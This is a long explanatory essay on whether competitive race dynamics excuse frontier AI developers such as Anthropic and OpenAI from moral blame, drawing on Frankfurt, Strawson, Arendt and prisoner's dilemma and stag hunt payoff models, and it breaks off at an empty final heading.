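# Does the AI race excuse the developers who take part in it?

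## What is the claim that the race is to blame and not the racers?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI systems. Executives and researchers at these companies say openly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Many of them also say that no developer can safely stop while its rivals carry on. Some people conclude from these two claims that the competition between developers is morally to blame for the danger, and that no single developer is.

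In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic sets out how it means to manage catastrophic risks, including "existential threats". Until February 2026, the policy included a promise to stop training if a model crossed a certain threshold and Anthropic could not be certain the model was safe. Anthropic then dropped the promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

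In the current text, Anthropic blames "a collective action problem", where choices that look sensible to each party together produce a result none of them wants. It argues that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than before. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

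OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a similar view in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said that OpenAI would hold back on its own where necessary, but that this would not be enough. He also said that OpenAI steers its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but he declined to endorse a great acceleration as the right course for the whole field.

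Even if a developer cannot stop alone, it can still take some steps alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable".

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether its developers are to blame. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed his warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Hubinger also believed Anthropic "is trying its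 best".

### How a race works

Suppose a city's bicycle couriers are paid by the parcel, and the dispatcher gives most jobs to the fastest riders. A rider who runs red lights earns more. Once several riders do it, Rosa, a courier who has always stopped, loses jobs to them, so she starts running lights too. Soon everyone rides faster, nobody has gained much on anybody else, and the streets are more dangerous. Most of the couriers would welcome a rule that made them all stop, but none of them can impose it.

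Race dynamics are a form of competition that rewards speed and makes each developer afraid of being slower or more careful than its rivals. Lotz quotes Amodei, who calls six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead may also grow, since developers increasingly use their current models to build the next ones. Safety testing takes time, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company that pays for it. Governments have a similar fear of falling behind. Axios quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying of an American pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

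In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several anonymous rounds. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that such competition will lead to catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. These are expert estimates that nobody can yet check against actual outcomes.

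Much depends on whether Rosa is in a prisoner's dilemma, where running the light is her best move whatever the other couriers do, or a stag hunt, where stopping is her best move if she trusts them to stop too.

### Explaining an outcome by its structure

Rosa might run red lights because she is impatient or careless of other people, or because of her situation. A structural explanation looks to the situation, accounting for an outcome by the positions, incentives and constraints people face and leaving aside their individual character or choices. A rough test is to imagine someone else in her place. If Rosa quits and a mild, cautious successor is running the same lights within a month, the pay scheme explains more than Rosa's temperament did.

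The blogger Scott Alexander gave this style of explanation its best-known image in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The essay describes more than a dozen cases in which competitors can get ahead by giving up something else they value. A factory owner would like to pay his workers better, but his prices would rise and cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. A scientist would like everyone to adopt stricter statistics, but if she adopted them alone she would lose the striking results that make a career. Competitors who make the sacrifice outcompete those who refuse, and in the end their relative positions are about the same as before but everyone is worse off. An outside observer could see the remedy at once, but no participant can carry it out alone.

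Alexander does not believe in the demon. He personifies the system to emphasize that nobody is in control of it. Some readers took a moral lesson from this, and one commented under a repost of the essay that much of what is wrong with the world "is the fault of no one". Nintil's *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch* argues that the picture is too bleak because it seems to assume that people are wholly selfish. It suggests that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. If this is right, fewer people are trapped than Alexander's essay implies, and the moral lesson applies to fewer of them.

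Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought the idea of structural risk into AI policy. Until then, analysts had mostly divided the dangers into misuse, where someone uses AI for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and on a single person or company whose better conduct would have made the harm much less likely. But in many situations, they observed, the level of risk would hardly change if one party behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

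The main example for this claim is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking under pressures that a better vision system would not have removed. They feared that an oversensitive braking system would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

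A structural explanation settles little about blame. In the same example, competition helps to explain why the engineers turned off the brake, but they still turned it off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer their perspective as a complement to the other two and use it to ask which rules and institutions need changing. They do not clear the engineers of blame. But the vocabulary makes it easy to conclude that no one is to blame. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests to him that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

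### Four senses of responsibility

One day Rosa runs a light and knocks down a pedestrian. To say that she is responsible could mean any of four things.

She may be responsible as a cause, because her bicycle broke his arm, in the same sense that a falling branch can be responsible for a broken arm. She may be blameworthy, meaning that resentment, guilt or censure is a fitting response to what she did. She may have a duty, for instance to call an ambulance or later to press for a safer pay scheme. Such a duty doesn't require past fault, since a passer-by who had no part in the collision may also have to call the ambulance. She may be legally liable, so that a court can punish her or make her pay. In many legal systems her employer could also be liable, even if it had done nothing wrong.

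People often have some of these kinds of responsibility without others. Suppose a hidden defect made Rosa's brakes fail when she tried to stop. She caused the injury and must still help the person she hurt, but nobody should blame her, and whether she has to pay depends on the local law.

Saeri and colleagues found that experts assign AI developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, the highest responsibility for addressing AI risks. The study defines responsibility by who is able to deal with a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. That is mostly responsibility as a duty, so someone could accept the finding and still think every developer blameless.

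There are two ways to escape blame, justification and excuse. A justification is a reason why the act was not wrong, all things considered. If Rosa slowed down, saw that the crossing was empty and rode through because she was carrying blood to an operating theatre, she may have done the right thing. An excuse is a reason why someone who acted wrongly is not to blame, or is less to blame. If a man had threatened to stab her unless she kept riding, running the light into a crowd might still have been wrong, but most people would blame the man.

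The difference matters after the event. If Rosa was justified, she can do the same tomorrow, and other couriers in her position may follow her example. If she was only excused, she has admitted that the act was wrong. She probably owes the pedestrian something, and she has reason to get out of the situation before it happens again. Excuses also come in degrees, so fear of losing a week's rent may reduce her blame without removing it.

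### The argument from structure

With these terms in hand, the case for saying that race dynamics free each developer from blame runs as follows.

1. The race is explained by incentives that would move anyone in the same position.
2. No developer could end the race by stopping.
3. Stopping alone would be ruinous or would make matters worse.
4. Nobody is to blame for joining in what they could neither prevent nor reasonably avoid.
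5. So nobody is to blame, though all contributed.

The first step is a structural explanation. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics project, gives one in explaining why developers kept accelerating after their own leaders had signed warnings about extinction. Researchers fear that a rival will get there first, staff find it hard to give up the money, companies pursue revenue, and states want the jobs. The post's conclusion is "It's all about incentives." In the courier case, this step is the observation that Rosa's successor would run the same lights.

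Steps 2 and 3 are close to what Anthropic says in its own policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly separates proposals a company can carry out alone, such as letting in outside evaluators, from those that need its rivals and the government, such as common limits on the pace of progress.

Step 3 joins two different defences with an "or". The first is that stopping would ruin the developer. That is at most an excuse, because the company still did wrong, even if it would be too much to ask it to destroy itself. The second is that stopping would make the world more dangerous, which would justify the developer in going on. For the first defence, a developer would have to show how much stopping would harm the company. For the second, it would have to show how its absence would affect everyone else, which is harder to establish, though easier for a developer to believe about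 itself. Anthropic's policy rests mainly on the second defence, but its remark about competitors blazing ahead fits either.

The moral principle is in step 4, and it too has two parts. Rosa cannot prevent the other couriers from running red lights, but that doesn't mean she cannot stop at one herself. Step 2 therefore shows only that she is not to blame for the existence of the race, and any excuse or justification for what she does within it has to come from step 3. Even then, the principle covers only joining in. If the city proposed a rule that would make every courier stop, and Rosa campaigned against it, the principle would not excuse her, because the pay scheme did not force her to campaign. The New York legislator Alex Bores makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. Axios reports that he accuses the company of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

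The developers' spokesmen offer premises for the argument but don't draw its conclusion. Pachocki thinks the need for AI systems that can defend against other AI is the strongest reason to keep going quickly, but warns in the same passage against letting it become "an excuse for recklessness". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people ...", which is hard to reconcile with an account that blames only the race.

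### "All are guilty, none are at fault"

This slogan is a convenient name for views that, like step 5, conclude that everyone has a share in the outcome but no one is to blame. Read literally, it looks like a contradiction. If "guilty" and "at fault" mean the same thing, the first half implies that Rosa is at fault and the second half implies that she is not. Anyone who wants to assert both halves has to give the two terms different senses.

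The mildest reading takes "guilty" to mean "contributed". Every courier made the streets more dangerous, and none deserves blame for it. This reading is consistent and matches step 5, but "guilty" is a strong word for a causal contribution. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that calling everyone guilty lets the actual culprits off in practice. A second reading takes "guilty" to mean "bound to help put things right", so each courier is obliged to make some effort to change the pay scheme, whether or not she has done anything blameworthy.

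On a third reading, "guilty" means "acted wrongly" and "not at fault" means "excused". This keeps most of the ordinary meaning of "guilty", but it requires the speaker to concede the most. A courier who adopts this reading admits that she should have stopped at the light. Likewise, a developer admits that racing was wrong, and can no longer say that it raced because the alternative was worse for the world.

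## Does explaining conduct by its incentives excuse it?

The first step of the argument from structure explains the race by incentives that would move anyone in the same position. Explaining conduct by its incentives does not in general excuse it, though many people take this explanation as an excuse before they reach the later steps. A contract killer's fee explains the killing about as well as anything could, but nobody thinks it makes him less to blame. If incentives excuse AI developers, they must do more than explain what the developers did. Perhaps they leave a developer unable to act otherwise, or show that it went ahead without any disregard for other people's safety.

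### One A for fifty students

In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2015) borrows an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher announces that the grades in a class will follow a curve, with one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. A friend might say she got it because she wrote an original and thoughtful paper. Garfinkel thinks this explanation is insufficient. Several students could have earned As by writing thoughtful papers if there had been no curve, but Mary had to write the best paper in the class because only one A was available.

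His diagnosis is that an explanation answers a question, usually one that contrasts what happened with something else. If we ask why only one student got an A when five might have deserved it, the answer is that the teacher had fixed the number. Mary got it rather than Bob because her paper was better. The curve makes the comparison with Bob matter, but it would have been the same if Bob had won. One can also ask why Mary got an A and Barack Obama did not, and Haslanger's answer is that Mary had enrolled in the course and sat the exam.

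Haslanger uses the example to defend structural explanations, not to discuss blame, but it also helps show what such explanations leave open. Incentives explain well why any company at all is racing to build the most capable AI, and that explanation would still hold if any one company disappeared. But an explanation of why Anthropic is racing when most technology companies are not has to include facts about Anthropic. Its founders, who had worked at OpenAI, started a rival company in 2021 and chose to train frontier models, which corresponds to enrolling in the course in Haslanger's example. Incentives common to all the leading developers also can't explain the differences between them, such as Anthropic's decision to delay a training run. People blame a particular person or company, so they need an explanation specific to that person or company.

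In one respect, the classroom analogy makes the structural explanation look stronger than it is. The teacher's rule guarantees exactly one A whatever the students do, but no rule fixes the number of companies at the frontier. If one left, another might not take its place.

This line of thought is harder to apply when the structure also seems to explain which individual acts. Haslanger describes a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented and have no prejudices about gender roles. They have a baby and cannot afford decent childcare. Women in their community earn on average 75% of what men earn, so Lisa gives up her job. The structure explains why Lisa rather than Larry quit. Haslanger calls quitting Lisa's "only real option" as a wife and mother in that system. But she also holds that Lisa's choice can be rational and autonomous, and that as an individual Lisa could have acted differently,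 including by leaving Larry and the baby.

Haslanger explains how both can be true using a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her entrance causes him to stand at that moment, while the rules of etiquette explain why he stands rather than clapping or taking off his hat. The two causes do not compete, because they explain different things. Similarly, an executive's decision can explain why a company began training a larger model in a given month, and the race can explain why executives in that position tend to make such decisions.

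Nobody blames Lisa, because she has wronged nobody and bears much of the loss from her choice herself. If she had robbed the neighbours to pay for childcare, the wage gap might have explained the robbery just as well, but the neighbours would still have had a complaint against her. Her lack of good options might reduce the blame, but someone would have to show separately how few options she had and how bad they were.

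In another paper, Haslanger sets out the case against focusing on people's bad attitudes, including the practical worry that people resent blame for problems much bigger than themselves and then resist change. This may be a good reason for a campaigner to talk to AI staff about rules rather than guilt, but it does not bear on whether any of them is guilty.

### Acts and outcomes that nobody could avoid

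People who appeal to the race often add that it would have gone on whatever they did. They are relying on the principle that we are morally responsible for an act only if we could have acted differently. Most philosophers once took this principle for granted, but Harry Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that it is false.

Suppose Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, the threat terrifies him so much that he forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt thinks he is not responsible for that act. In another version, Jones would have given in to the threat if necessary, but he acts on the decision he had already made. The threat didn't influence what he did, and Frankfurt sees no reason to excuse him.

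One might object that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt adds a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and can tell what he is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it through hypnosis, a potion or direct control of his brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt concludes that a person escapes responsibility when he acted only because he could not do otherwise. If he had sufficient reasons of his own for acting, the lack of an alternative does not excuse him.

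The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes an influential reply to Frankfurt, which argues that his example does not present a responsible person who had no alternative. Black needs an early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a twitch. If the sign guarantees the decision, the matter is settled before Jones decides, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still decide against Black's wishes, so he had an alternative.

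Frankfurt's defenders have built new cases to avoid the dilemma. In one by Derk Pereboom, Joe is considering an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him, and a device in his brain would make him cheat if one did. No such reason occurs to him, though it could have at any moment, and he cheats without the device's help. Nothing guaranteed his choice in advance, and he seems responsible for it even though he could not have chosen to be honest. Critics have attacked this case too, and philosophers remain divided.

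We don't need to settle this dispute to judge AI developers, because they are not in Jones's position. Nobody is standing by to make Anthropic or OpenAI train a model if it decides not to. But a single developer may be unable to prevent the outcome that somebody trains dangerous models. Frankfurt's example is about an inevitable act, and its lesson does not automatically apply to inevitable outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a separate principle for outcomes, which holds that we are responsible for a consequence only if we could have prevented it. Suppose Black wants Jones to vote Republican, and Jones does so unprompted. Someone can hold Jones responsible for voting as he did and still deny that he is responsible for the Republican having one more vote, because the Republican would have received that vote anyway.

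In William Rowe's counterexample, someone throws a switch that sends an approaching train down a track where a dog is tied. She doesn't know that Peter is waiting to throw it if she doesn't. The dog will die either way, but Rowe holds her responsible for its death.

Part of this disagreement comes from how one describes the outcome. From any one developer's point of view, it may be inevitable that somebody builds dangerous AI, but it is not inevitable that the developer's own model causes a particular harm. So even if the principle about consequences is right, it does not cover the harm that a company's own model causes.

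Motives also matter under Frankfurt's revised principle. A developer that would build frontier models anyway, for the money or the good it expects AI to do, is like the Jones who acts on his own earlier decision. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". If he would think a halt undesirable even if every rival were ready to stop, infeasibility is not his only reason for carrying on. But he may mean that a halt is undesirable because rivals would not stop. Pachocki comes closer to what the principle requires when he says that OpenAI works towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. But that leaves open why OpenAI has to remain there. Outsiders can rarely be sure of such motives, and developers may not be sure of their own.

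### What an excuse has to show

Rosa will resent a stranger who steps on her hand out of contempt, but not one who steps on it while trying to help her up, even if it hurts just as much. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Peter Strawson (1963) built an account of blame on reactions like this. People expect some good will from one another, or at least no ill will or indifference. Resentment is a response to someone who seems to fall short of this, and moral indignation is the same response on behalf of someone else.

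Strawson distinguished two sorts of plea. "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative" are excuses. They treat the person as fully responsible in general, but show that he could have caused this injury while having the attitude we demand of him. "He's only a child" exempts the person. It gives us reason to stop resenting him or reasoning with him as an equal, and to think instead about how to manage or train him. Strawson called this the objective attitude.

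Executives who warn in public that their technology could cause a catastrophe can hardly plead ignorance. Competitive pressure is a more promising excuse. Strawson's list of excuses includes "They left him no alternative", so pressure can excuse in principle. But he describes the person who makes this plea as having caused the injury reluctantly, for reasons that "acceptably override his reluctance", which comes close to a justification. Either way, however strongly developers feel the pressure, it must give them a reason good enough to be compatible with proper regard for the people at risk.

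Two couriers under the same pay scheme can have very different attitudes toward pedestrians. Rosa runs red lights because she would otherwise lose her rent, but she slows down at crossings and petitions the city for a rule against it. A colleague runs them at full speed and enjoys the bonus. The pay scheme helps explain both couriers' behaviour, but his gives more cause for resentment because only his shows contempt for pedestrians.

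A developer that skips a safety test to protect its market share has put its own position ahead of other people's safety. The competition explains that choice, but it doesn't show that the developer had enough regard for those people. The case is different if the developer carries on because it sincerely believes they would be in greater danger if it stopped. It may be mistaken, but it bears them no ill will. Whether it shows enough regard for them probably depends on how hard it has looked for evidence against a belief that serves its interests. Hubinger offers this sort of defence when he says that Anthropic "is trying its best", and the way to assess it is to look at what the company gives up voluntarily.

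Talk of race dynamics can also encourage the objective attitude. An economist may predict that any company in a given market will cut back on testing, and a regulator may set fines accordingly, without either resenting anybody. Strawson thought we could view normal adults this way for a time, as "an aid to policy" or as relief from the strain of dealing with them. We adopt this attitude because it is useful for thinking about regulation, not because we have discovered that AI executives are like small children. They negotiate with governments, publish essays defending their decisions, and plainly expect others to reason with them.

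### "Why did you become a cog?"

Adolf Eichmann, an SS lieutenant colonel, organised the transport of Jews to extermination camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he described himself as a small cog in Hitler's machine. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, written in 1964, Arendt (2023) accepts much of this as political science. She argues that describing how a bureaucracy works requires treating the people in it as replaceable parts. From that point of view, the defendants in the postwar trials were right to say, "if I had not done it, somebody else could and would have."

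A court tries an individual, not a system, and asks whether he committed the crime and why. If he answers that the system did it and he was only a cog in it, the court will ask "why, if you please, did you become a cog", or why he went on being one. Arendt, in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her book on the trial, compares Eichmann to a criminal who points to the crime statistics and says that somebody had to commit that day's expected crimes. In *The Ethics of Eichmann's Defense*, Wagner (2016) observes that such a criminal may have his statistics right. His mistake is to describe his own act in such general terms that he leaves out his ability to act differently.

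Arendt treats the system as a mitigating circumstance but not an excuse, much as a court may treat a defendant's poverty. She does accept complete powerlessness as a valid excuse, but she means the powerlessness of people who withdrew from public life under the Nazis and were later accused of irresponsibility. It excused them for failing to stop the regime. People who took part could not use the same excuse because, she argues, an adult who obeys in politics is really giving support. On this view, a developer that keeps racing cannot excuse itself by saying it was powerless to end the race.

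Later work has weakened Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. *The Banality of Evil* (2014) reports the historian Bettina Stangneth's finding that he was a consummate actor who reinvented himself for each audience. If so, the humble functionary he presented at his trial was one of his roles, which is a reason to be careful with anyone's account of how little choice they had. Arendt also described Eichmann as unable to think, which raises a philosophical problem, because someone who truly cannot think may not be responsible for anything. Formosa (2006), in *Moral Responsibility for Banal Evil*, replies that Nazi domination was never complete enough to stop a normal adult in Eichmann's position from thinking about what he was doing. He suggests that responsibility shrinks in proportion to coercion. On his view, camp prisoners whom the guards forced to harm other prisoners may be only partly responsible,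 while Eichmann, who lived in far better conditions, is fully responsible.

On that scale, AI executives and staff have very little excuse. No dictator has ordered them to work on frontier models, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that people can leave. Senior executives are also less like cogs than Eichmann claimed to be, since they help set the pace that others respond to. It is therefore fair to ask them Arendt's question.

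Developers may have a better answer than Eichmann did. He was tried in Jerusalem for his part in mass murder, which no reason for joining in could have made acceptable. Developers are imposing a risk, of disputed size, in the course of lawful work that may also do a great deal of good. "I joined because I thought I could make it safer" might be a respectable answer from them, if it is true. Arendt's reply applies to someone who admits or has been shown to have done wrong and then blames the system. It can't show that building frontier AI is wrong, which many people at these companies deny.

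### Arguments that would excuse nearly everyone

Sceptics about moral responsibility, such as Pereboom, would say that all of this assumes too much. Pereboom argues that a person deserves blame for an act only if she is its source in a demanding sense. If determinism is true, her act results from causes that existed long before she was born, so she is not its ultimate source. A sceptic can add that chance would not make her responsible either, since nobody controls a random event in her own brain. These arguments are serious, and pointing out that people blame one another does not answer them.

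Strawson also pointed out that determinism would not mean that everyone who injures someone does so out of ignorance or for an acceptable reason. That would require "the reign of universal goodwill". He thought that people could not give up resentment and gratitude in general without giving up ordinary human relationships. A sceptic may answer that an attitude can be unavoidable and still be unfair to its target.

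If the sceptic is right, AI executives do not deserve blame, but neither do their most reckless rivals or the con man who empties a pensioner's savings account. Careful developers and employees who resign on principle do not deserve praise either. This argument does not depend on the race, since it would work equally well if there were only one AI company in the world. A developer who relies on it also has to stop condemning its competitors. We could still say that a company ought to slow down, and restrain it if it didn't, because neither requires anyone to deserve blame.

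Situationism is the less sweeping claim that people's circumstances predict what they do better than their characters do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that circumstances could limit a person's alternatives so severely that praise and blame are no longer appropriate. Arendt offers some historical support for the claim about what predicts behavior. She recalls how easily most public figures in Germany changed their opinions after 1933, and says that respectable people were the first to yield. But she also describes a minority who refused to take part because they did not think they could live with themselves afterwards. Their refusal shows that people can still be able to act differently even when their circumstances predict what most of them will do.

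Incentives are an especially poor example of circumstances that take away a person's control, because they work through the person's ability to weigh reasons. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who accept much of Frankfurt's case, hold that responsibility depends on that ability. Executives who speed up development when a rival releases a new model, and would slow down if the law imposed heavy enough fines, show that they have it. By contrast, a brain tumour that makes someone violent may leave him unable to respond to reasons at all.

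If situationism excuses people, it excuses Rosa and most of the officials who went along with the Nazis, as well as AI developers. Situationism may also shift the blame to an earlier choice. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tom, who becomes violent when drunk and cannot stop himself from punching someone. We blame him because he chose to drink, but this is justified only if he could have foreseen roughly what drinking would lead to. By 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described in print how competition could lead people to take risks with AI. Someone who founded an AI company after that, and now says that the pressure to race is irresistible, could have considered that pressure before founding the company.

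## Does the race leave each developer only one choice?

A founder who could have foreseen the pressure to race may still say that, once the race began, the company had no choice but to keep up. People who say this usually mean that racing is a developer's best move whatever its rivals do. Game theory offers a way to test that claim about incentives. There is also now some experimental evidence on a separate question, whether people under the same incentives all behave alike.

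### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose only two couriers, Rosa and Ravi, work for the dispatcher, and each decides every morning whether to stop at red lights that day. Game theorists use a letter for each of Rosa's four possible payoffs. She gets R, the reward, if both stop; T, the temptation, if she runs the lights while Ravi stops; P, the punishment, if both run them; and S, the sucker's payoff, if she stops while Ravi runs them.

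In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Rosa therefore does better by running the lights whether Ravi stops (T > R) or runs them too (P > S). Ravi reasons the same way, so both run the lights and get P, although both would have preferred R.

In a stag hunt, R > T > P > S. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Suppose the extra parcels Rosa could win from a cautious Ravi are not worth the danger to her, but she would lose her job if he outpaced her. She then prefers to stop at the lights if she expects him to stop, and to run them otherwise. The game has two equilibria, one in which both couriers stop and one in which both run the lights. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing their choice alone.

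In either game, Rosa could offer the excuse that she would otherwise have lost out to Ravi. In the prisoner's dilemma, she would have run the lights even if she had been certain he would stop. In the stag hunt, her excuse depends on whether she had good reason to think he would run them.

### When an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a simple model of two sides, each deciding whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain. If the winner of the race keeps control of its AI, it gets W and the loser gets −W. The winner loses control with probability q, in which case both sides get −d. If neither side builds, both get 0.

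If one side races while the other holds back, the racer is sure to win. It keeps control with probability 1−q and gains W, or loses control with probability q and loses d, so its average payoff is T = (1−q)W − qd. The side that held back loses W in the first case and d in the second, so its average payoff is S = −(1−q)W − qd. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out on average and each gets P = −qd. If both hold back, each gets R = 0.

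P is always greater than S, so a developer does better by racing when its rival races. R is greater than P whenever there is any danger. The type of game therefore depends on whether T is greater than R, which is true when (1−q)W is greater than qd, or equivalently when q is below W/(W+d). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it.

If W is 1 and d is 9, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the threshold is 1/(1+9), or 10%. The table shows a developer's average payoffs below and above that threshold.

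| Developer | Rival | Payoff | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | R = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | T = (1−q)W − qd | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Races | Races | P = −qd | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Holds back | Races | S = −(1−q)W − qd | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, racing serves the developer's own interests best whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the developer gains 0.50 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets −0.45 by racing too and −1.40 by holding back. "We had no choice" is still an exaggeration, because the developer could have held back and taken the loss. But it can truthfully say that no assurance from its rival would have made holding back the better option for it.

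At 20%, a developer that races against a cautious rival lowers its own payoff from 0 to −1. It has no selfish reason to race unless it expects the rival to race, so its excuse becomes "we had no choice, because they were going to do it". We can then ask what it knew about the rival and how hard it tried to find out.

The developer would not have needed to be certain that its rival would hold back, either. On these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above (1−q)W/(qd). That threshold is 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, when q is 20%, and about 11% when q is 50%.

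### Whose gains and losses count

Developers who warn loudly about the danger therefore find it harder to claim that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Amodei as putting the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at between 10% and 25%. If q were 10%, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma only for someone who thought winning was more than a ninth as good as catastrophe is bad. If q were 25%, the threshold would be a third. Amodei's range is only a rough guide to q, since it may include catastrophes other than the winner losing control.

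W and d also depend on whom the player cares about. One commenter under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that for an individual leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever. An executive who thinks mainly of that, or of a personal fortune, could have a large W and a modest d. One who also counts everyone else a catastrophe would kill should have a much larger d. If d is 99 times W, the threshold falls to 1%. A developer may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma partly because it gives little weight to other people's lives, which would count against it on Strawson's account of excuses.

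Executives may fairly answer that they also count the good AI could do for others, such as curing diseases, but a cure helps patients whichever company finds it. If such benefits are large enough and the danger is small enough, both sides prefer a race to a joint halt, a game known as deadlock. Developers in a deadlock are getting what they want, so they are not trapped. They need to justify imposing the risk, and pressure from rivals is irrelevant as an excuse.

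### How much the assumptions matter

The model has two players who each make one decision, and each has an even chance of winning if both race. It assumes that the first superintelligence determines the whole outcome, that the danger is the same however fast it arrives, and that neither player gains anything if both hold back.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, because it applies when the rival has held back and so cannot win. But the worse losing would be, the more confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a developer facing a q of 20% would need to be 62% confident instead of 44%.

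The assumption that a joint halt is worth nothing (R = 0) could be wrong in either direction. If both sides used the time to make AI safer and then built it, R would be positive and the race would become a stag hunt at a lower level of danger. If a halt delayed medicines that people needed, R would be negative and the danger would have to be greater before the race became a stag hunt.

Limiting the game to two players favours the optimists, because one defector can spoil a hunt that needs five people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among firms to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. When the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, whereas with fewer firms they can expect to gain from it. In the model, splitting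 the same resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed. This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that sensible companies could race towards something that none of them should want.

A similar problem arises inside each company. An OpenAI researcher who fears catastrophe may think that quitting would hardly change the odds, while staying brings a large salary. A joint halt might suit all such researchers even though each has a personal reason to stay.

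Developers also have more options than racing or holding back. In an earlier model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, describes the model as one in which competitive pressure leads teams to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. Even under that pressure, a developer that would lose too much by stopping may still be able to spend one more month on testing.

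Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race, in which three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule chosen to serve the labs' joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the world gets only part of the benefit.

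The model supports the second step of the argument from structure, that no developer could end the race by stopping, but it does not imply that restraint by one lab is worthless. Its figures illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements of real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the rivalry so that racing labs would choose the speed he had assumed.

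### Racing without a reason to race

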